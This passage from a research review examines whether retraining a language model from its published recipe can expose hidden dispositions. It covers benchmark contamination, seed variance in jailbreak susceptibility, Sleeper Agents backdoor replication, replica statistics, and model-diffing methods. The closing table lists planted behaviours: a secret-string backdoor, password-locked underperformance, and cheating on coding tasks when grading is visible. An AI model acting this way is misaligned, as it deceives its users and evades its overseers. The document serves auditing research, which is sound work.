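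This is strong evidence of memorisation, because skill at mathematics does not let a model guess the exact wording of a question. It is less certain that memorisation explains the gains from random rewards. Wu and colleagues tested this with newly generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data. They argued that if Qwen's mathematical skill caused the gains, random rewards should help on these problems too. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, but random rewards gave no reliable gain. Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data ended, rewards not based on correct answers changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

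One objection is that long sums with decimals differ from competition problems in more than their novelty, so random rewards might have failed there for other reasons. Another is that some of the gain was not real. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, reported improvements over starting scores that were too low. Changing the prompt alone can change those scores a lot. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by Shao's own team, reports a 19.4% improvement on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from an irrelevant prompt, with no training.

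*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) defends experiments with random rewards against the charge of contamination. It argues that its training datasets do not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's training data because none of them appears among the sources Alibaba lists for the model. The argument works only if Alibaba's list is complete, which outsiders cannot check.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and lists three competing explanations: the clip, contamination, and the strength of the model. Supporters of the third say that the clip's effect is too small to matter and that some models other than Qwen also gain. According to the review, the question is still open because the studies used different prompts, clip settings and models. But the first two explanations are compatible. Wu and colleagues themselves think the clip made Qwen recall memorised answers more readily. If the clip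 amplifies whatever a model already tends to write, it could amplify both the Python habit and the memorised answers.

This is probably the nearest that retraining has come to exposing something undocumented about a released model. Researchers applied the same later training to several base models, rather than repeating Qwen's original training, and the Qwen family responded in a way that its published description didn't explain. That result told them where to look, but the proof of memorisation came from a much simpler test that needed only Qwen's downloaded weights. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Alibaba's technical report had already acknowledged possible contamination because the training and validation sets of MATH, the dataset behind MATH-500, are so similar. Outsiders showed how extensive it was. There is no sign that the contamination was deliberate, since benchmark questions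 and their solutions are all over the web.

The discovery also affects the R1 replications, most of which used Qwen and measured success on AIME 2024 and MATH-500. Wu and colleagues did not test the 32B model, but they found that the general-purpose 7B model completed 13% of truncated AIME 2024 questions and none from AIME 2025. Comparing the models from DeepSeek, Yu's team and Hu's team is still fair because all three started from the same base model, but their scores may overstate how well they reason.

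*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes that training a model with random rewards could reveal its dormant abilities, and reports experiments on OLMo 2, Qwen and Llama. In one experiment, the training prompts were strings of random tokens. Adding the instruction to solve a maths problem sharply changed the outcome, although neither the random tokens nor the reward contained useful information. The same approach might bring out a planted disposition if the training prompts were close enough to its trigger, but this is speculation, and the experiments measured task performance.

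### What the replicators measured

The results tables in Zhang and colleagues' survey list scores on three tests, all in mathematics. The other efforts covered only a slightly broader range.

| Effort | Abilities measured | Habits or dispositions measured |
|---|---|---|
| Leahy's GPT-2 | Predicting text | None |
| RoBERTa | Understanding language | None |
| Open copies of CLIP | Classifying and retrieving images | None |
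| *DAPO* | Mathematics | Examples of the model rechecking its work |
| *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | Mathematics, science, general knowledge | How often answers contained words such as "wait" or "recheck" |
| Open-R1 | Mathematics | None in the survey |
| *Spurious Rewards* | Mathematics | How often answers contained Python code |

The last column lists only reasoning habits relevant to getting the right answer. For instance, Hu and colleagues counted five words and phrases that suggest reflection and saw longer, more reflective answers emerge around step 680 of training. They wanted to know whether their model had developed the "aha moment" that DeepSeek described, but they did not compare how often the two models reflected.

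The survey discusses safety as a direction for future work. The studies it cites there tested R1 directly or compared it with competitors, and one found that R1 gave more unsafe responses than OpenAI's models. As the survey describes them, none compared R1 with a replica to see whether the unsafe responses came from the published method or from something in DeepSeek's data.

These projects reported no suspicious disposition in R1, which is very weak evidence that it has none. A replica's AIME score would have been much the same whether or not R1 had a secret loyalty, and it did not even reveal R1's political censorship, which any user could find by asking it political questions. Hu and colleagues released their models' weights, data and code, so someone could make a better comparison by putting the same political, commercial and safety questions to those models and to R1-Zero. However, R1-Zero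 has a different base model, which might explain any difference in the answers.

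## How much do honest attempts at the same result differ?

Two models trained from the same published account can behave differently even if nobody hid anything. The people training the replica may have departed from what the developer did, perhaps because the account left out a setting, or chance may have sent the two runs different ways. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, write this as an equation for any repeated measurement:

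Y = μ + D + ε

Y is the measured result, and μ is the average that faithful runs would give. D is the shift caused by departing from the specified experiment, and ε is chance variation. Averaging over many runs shrinks the effect of ε but does not change D. A hidden ingredient in the original would also cause a persistent shift, so a replicator needs to know how large D and ε usually are in honest attempts.

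### Repeating published experiments

Most of the evidence about D comes from attempts to repeat the experiments in research papers. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to reimplement the methods of 255 papers, the oldest from 1984, without looking at the original code. He counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, with some leeway on exact numbers. He reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5%.

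Raff wrote to authors about 50 of the papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, and only one of the 24 whose authors didn't. The information missing from the papers evidently mattered a great deal, although authors who knew that their results were sound may also have been more willing to answer. Raff blamed his failures on unclear notation and missing steps and settings, and said he had rarely suspected that a result was false. He never managed to reproduce a paper that needed a computer cluster, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to retrain a language model. He acknowledges that these results reflect one person's skills and interests.

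In 2019 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began asking authors for their code and a reproducibility checklist, and invited outsiders to repeat the results of accepted papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under half to nearly three quarters within a year. Volunteers signed up to reproduce 173 papers, and reviewers assessed 84 of their reports. The organisers chose not to summarise these as a "reproducibility score" because most of the findings were too mixed. On the checklist, error bars were marked as not applicable for 36% of submissions, so anyone repeating those experiments would not have known how much variation to expect.

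Having the code helps a lot, but attempts to repeat a result can still differ. Wang and colleagues had five people separately repeat the main results of 36 ICML 2026 papers whose authors had released code. Each person started from the same version of the code.

| Outcome | Share of 1,463 results (%) |
|---|---|
| The published score matched, and the five attempts were close together | 47.9 |
| The published score matched, but the attempts varied by more than 10% of it | 22.4 |
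| The experiment ran, but the published score did not match | 12.5 |
| Missing files, software conflicts or faulty code stopped the experiment | 12.7 |
| The experiment needed too much computing power or restricted access | 4.4 |

A published score counted as a match if it was within about three standard deviations of the average of the five attempts, or within 1% of that average, whichever range was wider. Two standard deviations would be more usual, but five attempts give only a rough estimate of the average and the spread. Of the results that people could run, 15% failed to match, while chance alone should cause about 5% to fail. The other failures need another explanation, and there are plausible mundane ones. For example, the team needed a rule for cases where a paper and its own code disagreed. Not all the tests were hard, since nearly two fifths of the matching results came from evaluating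 a finished model rather than training one.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much replication depends on unrecorded decisions. AI agents working from the authors' code reproduced 76.4% of the matching results on average, and 92.6% when they started from a package in which another agent had repaired the code and recorded each fix and choice. The DAPO team's initial shortfall against DeepSeek's score may well have come from unrecorded decisions too.

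Agents do much worse when they have to train the model themselves. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents one central result to reproduce from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The best success rate was 41% for papers with released code, data and weights, 27% for papers without released weights, where the agent had to do the training, and 15% for papers without code. But failed attempts had used only 29% of their computing budget on average, which means many agents stopped early. A failed replication by an agent like these is therefore weak evidence that anything is wrong with the paper, and even weaker evidence that its authors hid something.

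### The same model can score differently

Some of the variation comes from testing the model after training. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, and a seed fixes those picks. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine reasoning models 20 times each, changing only this seed. On two short mathematics exams, AIME 2024 and the 40-problem AMC 2023, the scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points. One more correct answer on AIME raises the score by 3.3 points.

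| What changed between tests of the same model | Largest effect reported (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The seed | 15 |
| The temperature, which sets how randomly the model picks tokens | 15 |
| The cut-off for excluding unlikely tokens | 8 |
| The computer cluster | 8 |
| The testing software | 4.5, though usually 1 to 2 |

The wording and format of the prompt mattered too. Instruction-tuned models did worse when the tester left out the question format they were trained on. The differences between computer clusters remained after averaging over several seeds, so they behave more like a D than like chance.

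Several published improvements disappeared when Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the models under the same conditions. The OpenRS paper had reported gains of 10 to 15 points from applying reinforcement learning to a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On retesting, one of the OpenRS models averaged 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the model it started from. Of the models trained this way from the same starting point, only DeepScaleR clearly improved across the tests.

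This source of variation is easy to reduce because no model has to be retrained. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests. Using more questions also helps. The small distilled model's scores had a standard deviation of 4.8 points on AIME 2024 but only 0.3 on the 500 problems of MATH-500. Someone comparing a replica with an original should at least test both on the same machines with the same software, rather than take the original's score from the developer's paper.

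### A planted behaviour that replicated unevenly

These studies measured abilities. The best-known attempt to replicate a hidden disposition followed the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* study, in which researchers planted a behaviour that appeared only with a trigger and found that standard safety training did not remove it. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes this attempt, which used Meta's Llama models. At first, all the replicators' models showed the planted behaviour every time they met the trigger. Whether later training removed it depended on details of the earlier training and on the choice of Llama model. One of those details had the opposite effect from the one the original study reported. In some runs the behaviour disappeared and then came back as training continued.

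The replicators don't conclude that the original study was wrong. It used a different model, Anthropic's Claude, and they could not tell from the paper how its team chose one setting that seems to matter. Other researchers had already failed to plant lasting behaviours, though they used smaller models and fewer training examples.

So the behaviour was easy to reproduce, but its persistence was not. This could mislead someone who compares an original with a replica. Suppose a developer publishes all its data, including some documents that happen to cause an odd disposition. The disposition might survive later safety training in the original but disappear in the replica. An outsider would then find a behaviour that only the original has and suspect the developer of leaving something out, even though the published data caused it.

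### Why identical settings give different models

A model's weights begin as random numbers, and the training program shuffles the text into a random order. A seed fixes both, so two runs with different seeds differ in both. Fine-tuning involves similar random choices. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) at first compared fine-tuning methods on the assumption that running the same one twice would give the same score. Later runs that changed only the seed gave scores that varied about twice as much as the usual error bar suggested, because that error bar accounts for the choice of test questions but not for differences between training runs.

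Training runs that reuse the same seed can still differ, because processors can add the same numbers in a different order and so round them differently. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 101 after rounding.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly such differences grow. They started three runs of a one-billion-weight model with the same initial weights, seed, code and settings. After one training step, at least 93 of the model's 99 blocks of weights differed between any two runs, by two or three parts per million. After 100 steps the difference was about 2%, and almost the same whether or not the runs shared a machine. When the researchers repeated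 a whole training run with its original seed, the new weights ended up 94% as far from the original weights as the weights from a run with a different seed did. Special arithmetic can make runs exactly repeatable, but ordinary training code doesn't use it.

The main experiment by Chang and colleagues tested whether models with such different weights still behave alike.

### Same training, different weak spots

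A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get an answer to a request that a model's safety training should make it refuse. Chang and colleagues tested whether the same jailbreaks would work on two models with the same training. They started with 75 base models from DataDecide, a public collection, each with one billion weights. These covered 25 pretraining datasets with different sources and filtering, with three models per dataset that differed only in their pretraining seed. The researchers gave every base model the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, and did so twice with different seeds, producing 150 models.

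Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a separate model judged which answers were refusals. This gave each model a non-refusal rate for every prompt, which is the share of its answers that were not refusals. The researchers then correlated the rates of pairs of models across all the prompts. A correlation of 1 means the prompts that work best on one model also work best on the other, in the same proportions, and 0 means there is no such relationship.

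Twenty answers are too few to measure a rate precisely. A prompt that works half the time could easily work on eight attempts out of 20, or on 12. Even two identical models would therefore not correlate at 1. Chang and colleagues corrected for this with a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of model A × reliability of model B)

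A model's reliability is how closely its rates match when someone measures them again. To estimate it, the researchers split each model's 20 answers into two sets of ten, correlated the rates from the two sets, and adjusted the result upward because 20 answers give steadier rates than ten. For one dataset, models built on the same base model had an observed correlation of 0.930 and reliabilities of about 0.945, so the corrected correlation is 0.930 ÷ 0.945, or about 0.984.

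| How the two models are related | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, different post-training seeds | 0.984 |
| Same dataset and pretraining seed, but a new pretraining run | 0.844 |
| Same dataset, different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Different datasets and different pretraining runs | 0.779 |

The 0.844 figure comes from two full reruns on one dataset, where models with different pretraining seeds correlated at 0.814. The other figures are averages over all 25 datasets.

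Pretraining a second time on the same text lowered the correlation by 0.173. Changing the text as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The correlations ranked in the same order on all 25 datasets. By this measure, a replica retrained from scratch is hardly more like the original than a model trained on different text. Knowing the developer's seed would help very little. Sharing only the starting weights, or only the order of the text, made no detectable difference.

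The effect is just as visible in individual attacks. A prompt that worked on one model at least 90% of the time was equally reliable against another model from the same pretraining run in 75% of cases, but against a model from a new run on the same data in only 61%. Among 91 attack templates, the same one was most effective on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run and 27% of pairs that shared only the dataset. It would therefore be quite ordinary for an outsider to find a prompt that broke the original but not the replica.

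The judge missed many refusals, which is a reason for some caution. After a human check, the researchers lowered their estimate of the average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. However, two of them labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and models from the same pretraining run still agreed more. The pattern also held when the team used different safety examples in post-training.

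### How often a model fails

The dataset mattered much more for how often a model failed to refuse than for which prompts it failed on. Chang and colleagues averaged each model's non-refusal rate over all the jailbreaks and found that the dataset accounted for 49% of the variation between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are rough, since the 95% interval for the dataset's share runs from 12% to 70%. Still, this is more encouraging for replication, because overall rates depend partly on what is in the recipe.

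Chance variation is still large enough to make comparisons of single models unreliable. When the researchers used one model to estimate the average rate for its dataset, the standard error was 3.44 percentage points. The true differences between datasets were about as large, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. As a result, when the researchers compared two datasets using one model from each, they got the order wrong 23.4% of the time. Using three base models per dataset reduced the standard error to 1.99 points.

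These numbers give a rough estimate of how large a gap chance could produce. If an original and one replica each have an error of 3.44 points, the difference between them has a standard error of √(3.44² + 3.44²), or about 4.9 points, so a gap of nearly ten points would be unremarkable. Training more replicas gives a better estimate of what the recipe produces on average, but the original is still a single model with its own 3.44 points of error. Even with unlimited replicas, a gap of less than about seven points could easily be due to chance.

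That estimate applies to one disposition in small models, and others may vary more or less, but it suggests which hidden behaviours chance could mask. A model that praised one politician slightly too often might be impossible to tell from an honestly trained one. If a model did something nearly every time a password was used and its replicas never did, ordinary variation in overall rates could not explain the difference, but someone would have to try the password to discover it.

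### The wrong starting weights

Before their main experiment, Chang and colleagues tested their post-training by repeating the Allen Institute for AI's post-training of OLMo 2 1B. They started from the base weights named in its model card and followed the institute's published method.

The replica's refusal rates were within three points of the original's on all seven collections of prompts, but the two models did not match on individual prompts. The replica's non-refusal rates correlated with the original's at 0.811, before any correction, while two replicas that the team had trained with different seeds correlated with each other at 0.933. The team then compared the weights and found that the institute had started from another version in the same online repository, not the one named on the model card. When the team repeated the work from that version, the correlation with the original rose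 to 0.949.

Here replication exposed an error in a released model's documents, and it looks like an innocent mistake. The check worked because repeating only the post-training leaves little room for chance. The two replicas showed how closely honest attempts should agree, so 0.811 was obviously too low. Comparing weights also made sense because post-training changes them only a little. By the team's measure of distance, its own replicas were 42.6 apart after supervised fine-tuning, while the first replica was 4,955 from the institute's model at the same stage. The team would probably have missed the mistake if it had retrained the base model from scratch, because two honest pretraining runs on the same data in the main experiment had an observed correlation of only 0.767.

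Even from the right starting point, the replica's refusal rate on one collection of prompts was 5.2 percentage points lower than the original's. Two of the team's replicas differed from each other by 5.6 points on the same collection. When the researchers repeated only the preference training, starting from the institute's supervised fine-tuned model and using the institute's seed, refusal rates stayed within one point of the original's on all seven collections.

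### Many copies of BERT and Pythia

Earlier studies trained more copies of a model but mostly measured abilities. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of Google's BERT, each with different starting weights and a different order of training text. They distinguish claims about an artifact, meaning one particular trained model, from claims about the procedure that produced it. A replicator has to reason from one to the other, because the released model is an artifact and the recipe describes a procedure.

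The study is close to the ideal version of this check because it compares one original with many replicas. On most language tests, the original scored within the range of the 25 replicas. It beat all of them on QQP, which tests recognising duplicate questions, and did worse than them on SQuAD, which tests answering questions about a passage. If the original were just one more run of the same procedure, it would have a 2 in 26 chance of coming first or last on any given test. Over the ten tests, that should happen a little less than once on average. Two or three such results are more than expected, though the tests overlap too much for an exact calculation.

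Differences in training probably contributed. Sellam and colleagues worked at Google and used its published code, but the original dataset was no longer available, so they used a newer collection of the same kinds of text. They also changed some settings because they could not reproduce the original exactly. If researchers at the company that built a model can't repeat its training exactly three years later, outsiders should expect a few unexplained differences too.

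van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied 50 runs of Pythia, a family of open language models: ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy was nearly the same for different seeds, but the individual answers were not. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two models always choose the same answer and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. It settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, this would mean that two models chose the same answer about 62% of the time. Like the jailbreak study, *PolyPythias* found that models with similar totals can differ a good deal in the details.

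Two of the 50 runs went visibly wrong. Both were among the ten largest models, and both had sudden spikes in training error and unusual test scores. Someone whose only replica was a run like these might blame the original model for the difference. Scores for gender bias also varied a lot between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues think this reflects poor tests more than real differences in bias, and the same problem could affect any comparison of dispositions that relies on a small or badly made set of questions.

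Findings differ on which stage of training adds the most variation. According to Chang and colleagues, earlier work on BERT found that a new pretraining seed changed a model's answers on ordinary tasks less than a new fine-tuning seed did. They found the reverse for jailbreaks. The kind of model, the fine-tuning and the behaviour tested all differed, so either result could be a poor guide to other behaviours, such as expressing political opinions.

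### What is unknown above one billion weights

Nobody seems to have run an experiment like Chang and colleagues' on models with more than one billion weights, although the models people use every day are far larger. The nearest evidence comes from *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), whose team trained ten models with seven billion weights on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the seed for the starting weights. The team compared the models' scores on standard tests, not their dispositions, and van der Wal and colleagues note that the models are not public. Outsiders therefore cannot give them safety training and compare what they refuse. Training another set would be expensive, because each model takes about 15,000 processor hours.

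Larger models might agree more closely from one pretraining run to the next, but Chang and colleagues tested too few sizes to establish a trend. They compared three sizes on only one dataset, where a new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.204 for models with 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion.

Reinforcement learning is another gap, because Chang and colleagues stopped before that stage. Large developers now rely on it heavily, and it was the source of OpenAI's goblins. Because the model learns from its own answers, an early chance difference could change what it learns from later. Chance might matter more at that stage than in supervised fine-tuning, but none of these studies measured how far dispositions differ between honest runs. For now, anyone replicating a large assistant would have to train several replicas just to find out how much they differ.

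## How should the original be compared with its replicas?

Replicators want to know whether the original behaves like another run of the published recipe. They should settle most of the details of the comparison before training anything, because it is hard to set a fair standard for results they have already seen.

### Deciding what to test

The plan should first state which behaviours to test and how large a difference would count. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats a behaviour as a claim about rates that data can contradict, such as the claim that a model asked to summarise a famous novel writes more than 100 words at most 20% of the time. In the airline case, the claim might be that, on routes several airlines fly, the assistant recommends the favoured airline at most ten percentage points more often than the replicas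 do.

The plan should also specify the prompts, the number of answers to each, the number of replicas and the grounds for discarding a run. If researchers discard a faulty run, like the two in the Pythia study, only after seeing that it disagrees with the others, they will underestimate how much honestly trained runs vary.

For *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026), researchers retrained a detection model with three new seeds and applied tests they had declared beforehand. Several individual predictions held in all three runs, but only one run counted as a successful replication under the declared rule. If they had chosen the rule afterwards, they could have reported a much better result.

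The prompts should use wording that appears nowhere in the published training data. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a small Turkish language model whose developers found that some of their tests repeated wording from the training data. When they rephrased one set of requests that the model should refuse, it passed only 34 of 64 trials. For example, it refused to say how to make the nerve agent sarin, but answered when they asked in different words. A replica learns from the same published data, so it could also pass tests only because the wording is familiar, which would make the two models look more alike than they are.

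### Choosing the stage

It is usually best to begin with the last stage of training and work backwards. Chang and colleagues found that repeating a single late stage introduces little random variation, so even a small unexplained difference stands out. If the replica also shows the suspected behaviour, the behaviour probably came from the starting weights or the published material for that stage. The replicators can then search that material or replicate the previous stage.

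The main risk is starting from the wrong weights, as Chang's team did at first with OLMo 2. Another mistake is comparing a finished assistant with a replica that has not been through reinforcement learning. If the developer has released the weights from each stage of training, as the Olmo 3 team did, replicators can compare each replica with the original at the same stage.

### How many replicas to train

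One replica is too few because it might be unusual. The developers of *ufakzeka-1* trained three models on identical data, and these failed 3, 9 and 18 of 50 trials on a test of the model's identity. If the model with 18 failures had been the original and the one with three the only replica, an outsider might well have suspected that the original's training included something undisclosed.

The simplest test is to rank the models by how often they show the behaviour. Suppose the original was trained with the same recipe as its *m* replicas, so that only chance separates them. Each of the *m* + 1 models is then equally likely to rank first, so the original has a 1/(*m* + 1) chance of doing so. This is the smallest one-sided p-value the test can give. A one-sided p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, in the direction the replicators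 predicted. With three replicas, the minimum is 25%. Reaching the usual 5% takes 19 replicas, or 39 if a difference in either direction would count.

The ranking ignores the size of the gap. An original that recommends the airline 95% of the time gets the same p-value as one that barely beats the top replica. A prediction interval does use the size. It gives the range in which one more honest run should fall, here with 95% probability:

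interval = mean ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*m*)

The mean is the replicas' average rate, and *s* is the standard deviation of those rates, or roughly how far they typically lie from the mean. The 1 under the square root accounts for the original's own chance variation, and the 1/*m* accounts for error in the mean. The multiplier *t* sets the probability at 95%. It is large when there are few replicas, because a small sample gives a poor estimate of *s*.

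In the table, *s* is 3.44 points, the chance error of a single model in Chang's jailbreak experiment, and the rates are assumed to follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

| Replicas | Smallest one-sided p-value from ranking (%) | 95% prediction interval (points either side of the mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3 | 53.5 |
| 3 | 25.0 | 17.1 |
| 5 | 16.7 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 8.2 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 7.4 |

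With three replicas, *t* is 4.30, so the interval extends 4.30 × 3.44 × 1.155, or about 17 points, either side of the mean. Most of that width comes from having to estimate the standard deviation. If the replicators already knew that it was 3.44, the interval would extend about 8 points either side. They could narrow the interval by using a standard deviation from an earlier study, but that figure might not hold for the behaviour being tested.

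The normal distribution also fits poorly when rates are near 0% or 100%. If no replica ever shows the behaviour, *s* is zero and the interval has no width, so a single instance in the original would count as a discrepancy. In that case it is safer to use the ranking together with a minimum rate that the replicators fixed in advance.

Both calculations assume that the developer didn't choose the released model from several candidates. If it released the highest scorer of 12 runs, that model would have a 39% chance (12 in 31) of outscoring all of 19 single-run replicas, compared with 5% without selection. Selection has this effect on whatever the developer selected for and, to a lesser extent, on any behaviour correlated with it. If the developer has described its selection process, replicators should repeat it.

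### Running and scoring the models

All the models should answer the same prompts on the same machines, with the same software, prompt format and sampling settings. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) notes that fixing the seed does not guarantee identical answers when vLLM, a program for running language models, processes requests in batches. In three repeats of that benchmark, Qwen3.5-9B's main success rate was 30%, 30% and 29%, but the rate at which it complied with injected instructions was 57%, 46% and 47%. The second rate was based on fewer cases. Rates for unusual dispositions will often be based on few cases too, so they need more prompts.

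A model's standing instructions can also affect whether a hidden behaviour appears. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave some models hidden behaviours by training them on documents about a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. The models showed these behaviours when their instructions said they were PRISM-4, so a tester who left that line out might have missed the behaviours. Where they can, replicators should also run the original from its downloaded weights, without the instructions and filters of the developer's product.

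There are usually too many answers for people to read, so another language model has to judge them. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) found that one of their judges agreed with human labellers about as well as the labellers agreed with each other. A fair comparison also requires the judge to make similar errors on every model. Suppose an original and a replica both refuse 80% of harmful requests, but the judge recognises 95% of the original's refusals and only 85% of the replica's, which are less direct. The measured non-refusal rates would be 24% and 32%, an eight-point gap even though both models refuse equally often. To catch this, people should label a sample of answers from each model without knowing which model wrote each one, then calculate the judge's error rate for each model.

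### Testing many behaviours

If replicators test 20 unrelated behaviours at the 5% level, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which leaves 0.25% for each. A one-sided ranking test would then need 399 replicas. The prediction interval would grow from 7 to about 12 points either side with 20 replicas, and from 17 to about 79 with three. Three replicas are therefore enough to test one or two specific suspicions, but not to search widely for small differences.

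A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, the average share of reported differences that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and comparing each with a rising threshold. For 20 behaviours and a 5% rate, the threshold is 0.25% for the smallest p-value, 0.5% for the next and so on up to 5%. The replicators find the largest p-value that is below its threshold, then report that difference and all those with smaller p-values.

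Madras and colleagues had language models look for patterns in other models' behaviour. Without any correction, between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method. The team then used half of the queries to find patterns and half to test them with new answers. They measured the evidence for each pattern with an e-value, which works like the winnings from a one-dollar bet that the pattern is real. If it isn't, the bet returns no more than a dollar on average, so large winnings are strong evidence. Unlike the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the e-value version is valid however the behaviours are related, which matters because a model that flatters its users may well agree with their mistakes too.

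The correction lowered the false discovery rate to about the 10% target, but the searches found 36% fewer real patterns on average with the same number of queries. The researchers recovered some of these with DISCO, a method that doesn't require fixing the number of patterns in advance. A 10% rate seems reasonable for a list of leads, but anyone planning to accuse a developer publicly should first retest the difference.

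### Searching for differences nobody listed

Testing models against a list of behaviours misses any behaviour that nobody thought to list. Model diffing means looking for differences between two models without deciding beforehand what to look for. The name comes from "diff" tools, which show programmers what changed between two versions of their code.

Some methods need only the models' answers. Pope's team gives both models related prompts, then has a language model describe a difference based on about 20 pairs of answers. Another language model scores how well answers to other prompts fit the description, without being told which model wrote them. The team counts the difference only if the scores separate the two models after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. To test the method, the researchers instructed one copy of a Gemini model to adopt a persona and left another copy alone. They repeated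 this four times for each of 36 personas, and every time at least one description matched the persona, even though it came from prompts about something else.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found changes that Google had not documented. For example, the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Their methods failed on a model trained to assume its user was a woman, because the assumption never appeared in its answers to 1,000 ordinary prompts.

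A low p-value from such methods indicates only that two particular models differ, and two honest runs of the same recipe also differ. With enough prompts, almost any pair of models will show many statistically significant differences. Replicators can correct for this by running the same search between pairs of replicas and keeping only the differences that set the original apart from every replica.

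### Comparing what happens inside the models

Other methods compare activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. This is easiest when both models come from the same base model. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so a given activation has roughly the same meaning in both models, and researchers can subtract one model's activations from the other's.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared the activations of 33 fine-tuned models with those of the models they started from. They averaged the differences over the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. The average indicated the subject of the fine-tuning. After training on false facts about baking, for instance, it corresponded to words about cookery, and adding it to the model's activations turned unrelated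 answers into recipes. An AI investigator that could see these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, while the best investigator that could only chat with them did so for 39%.

The method also worked when the team subtracted the base model's activations instead of those of the assistant that had been fine-tuned, so it should suit a replica of the post-training alone. But these models had been trained on very uniform data. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, no investigator averaged better than a barely passing score. Broad training of the kind that produces an assistant left little or no trace. A developer who scattered a few planted examples through a large dataset would probably leave just as little trace.

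Subtraction does not work for a replica trained from scratch, because two separately trained models arrange their activations differently. Researchers can instead use a crosscoder, a small network that learns a common description of both models. They give the two models the same text and train the crosscoder to rebuild both sets of activations from one long list of features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognisable topic. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved some features for each model alone so that the crosscoder could represent the differences between them.

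Researchers used a crosscoder to compare Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B and found a feature for American exceptionalism that only Llama had. Strengthening it made Llama assert American superiority. They also found an unexpected feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. However, most of the features that the crosscoder assigned to one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only four of five crosscoders trained with different seeds and settings. The researchers recommend using the method for screening, followed by other tests, and make no claim about how any feature got into a model.

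### Activation-matched finetuning

Replicators who can't afford to retrain a model can build a cheaper reference. As described earlier, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* trains a clean public model to imitate the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts and then looks for prompts where the imitation fails. The training uses around 10,000 prompts from real conversations and minimises this quantity:

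mismatch = average over prompts of the sum over layers of ‖reference activations − suspect activations‖²

Only the reference model's weights change. The researchers then give both models new prompts and score each one:

anomaly score = sum over layers of (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers are in the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated, so a high score means the suspect is computing something the reference did not learn. The auditor reads the highest-scoring prompts and looks for a common theme.

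The team used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. In the table, a ranking score of 1 means the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour ranked highest.

| Suspect model | Hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Score for a random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | Cheats on coding tasks when the prompt reveals how they are graded | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 2 | Does badly on multiple-choice questions unless it sees a password | 0.87 | 0.17 |
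| Llama 2 ("Trojan 3") | Answers harmful requests that end in a secret string | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 | Quotes Voldemort when the user is obsessed with Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 |
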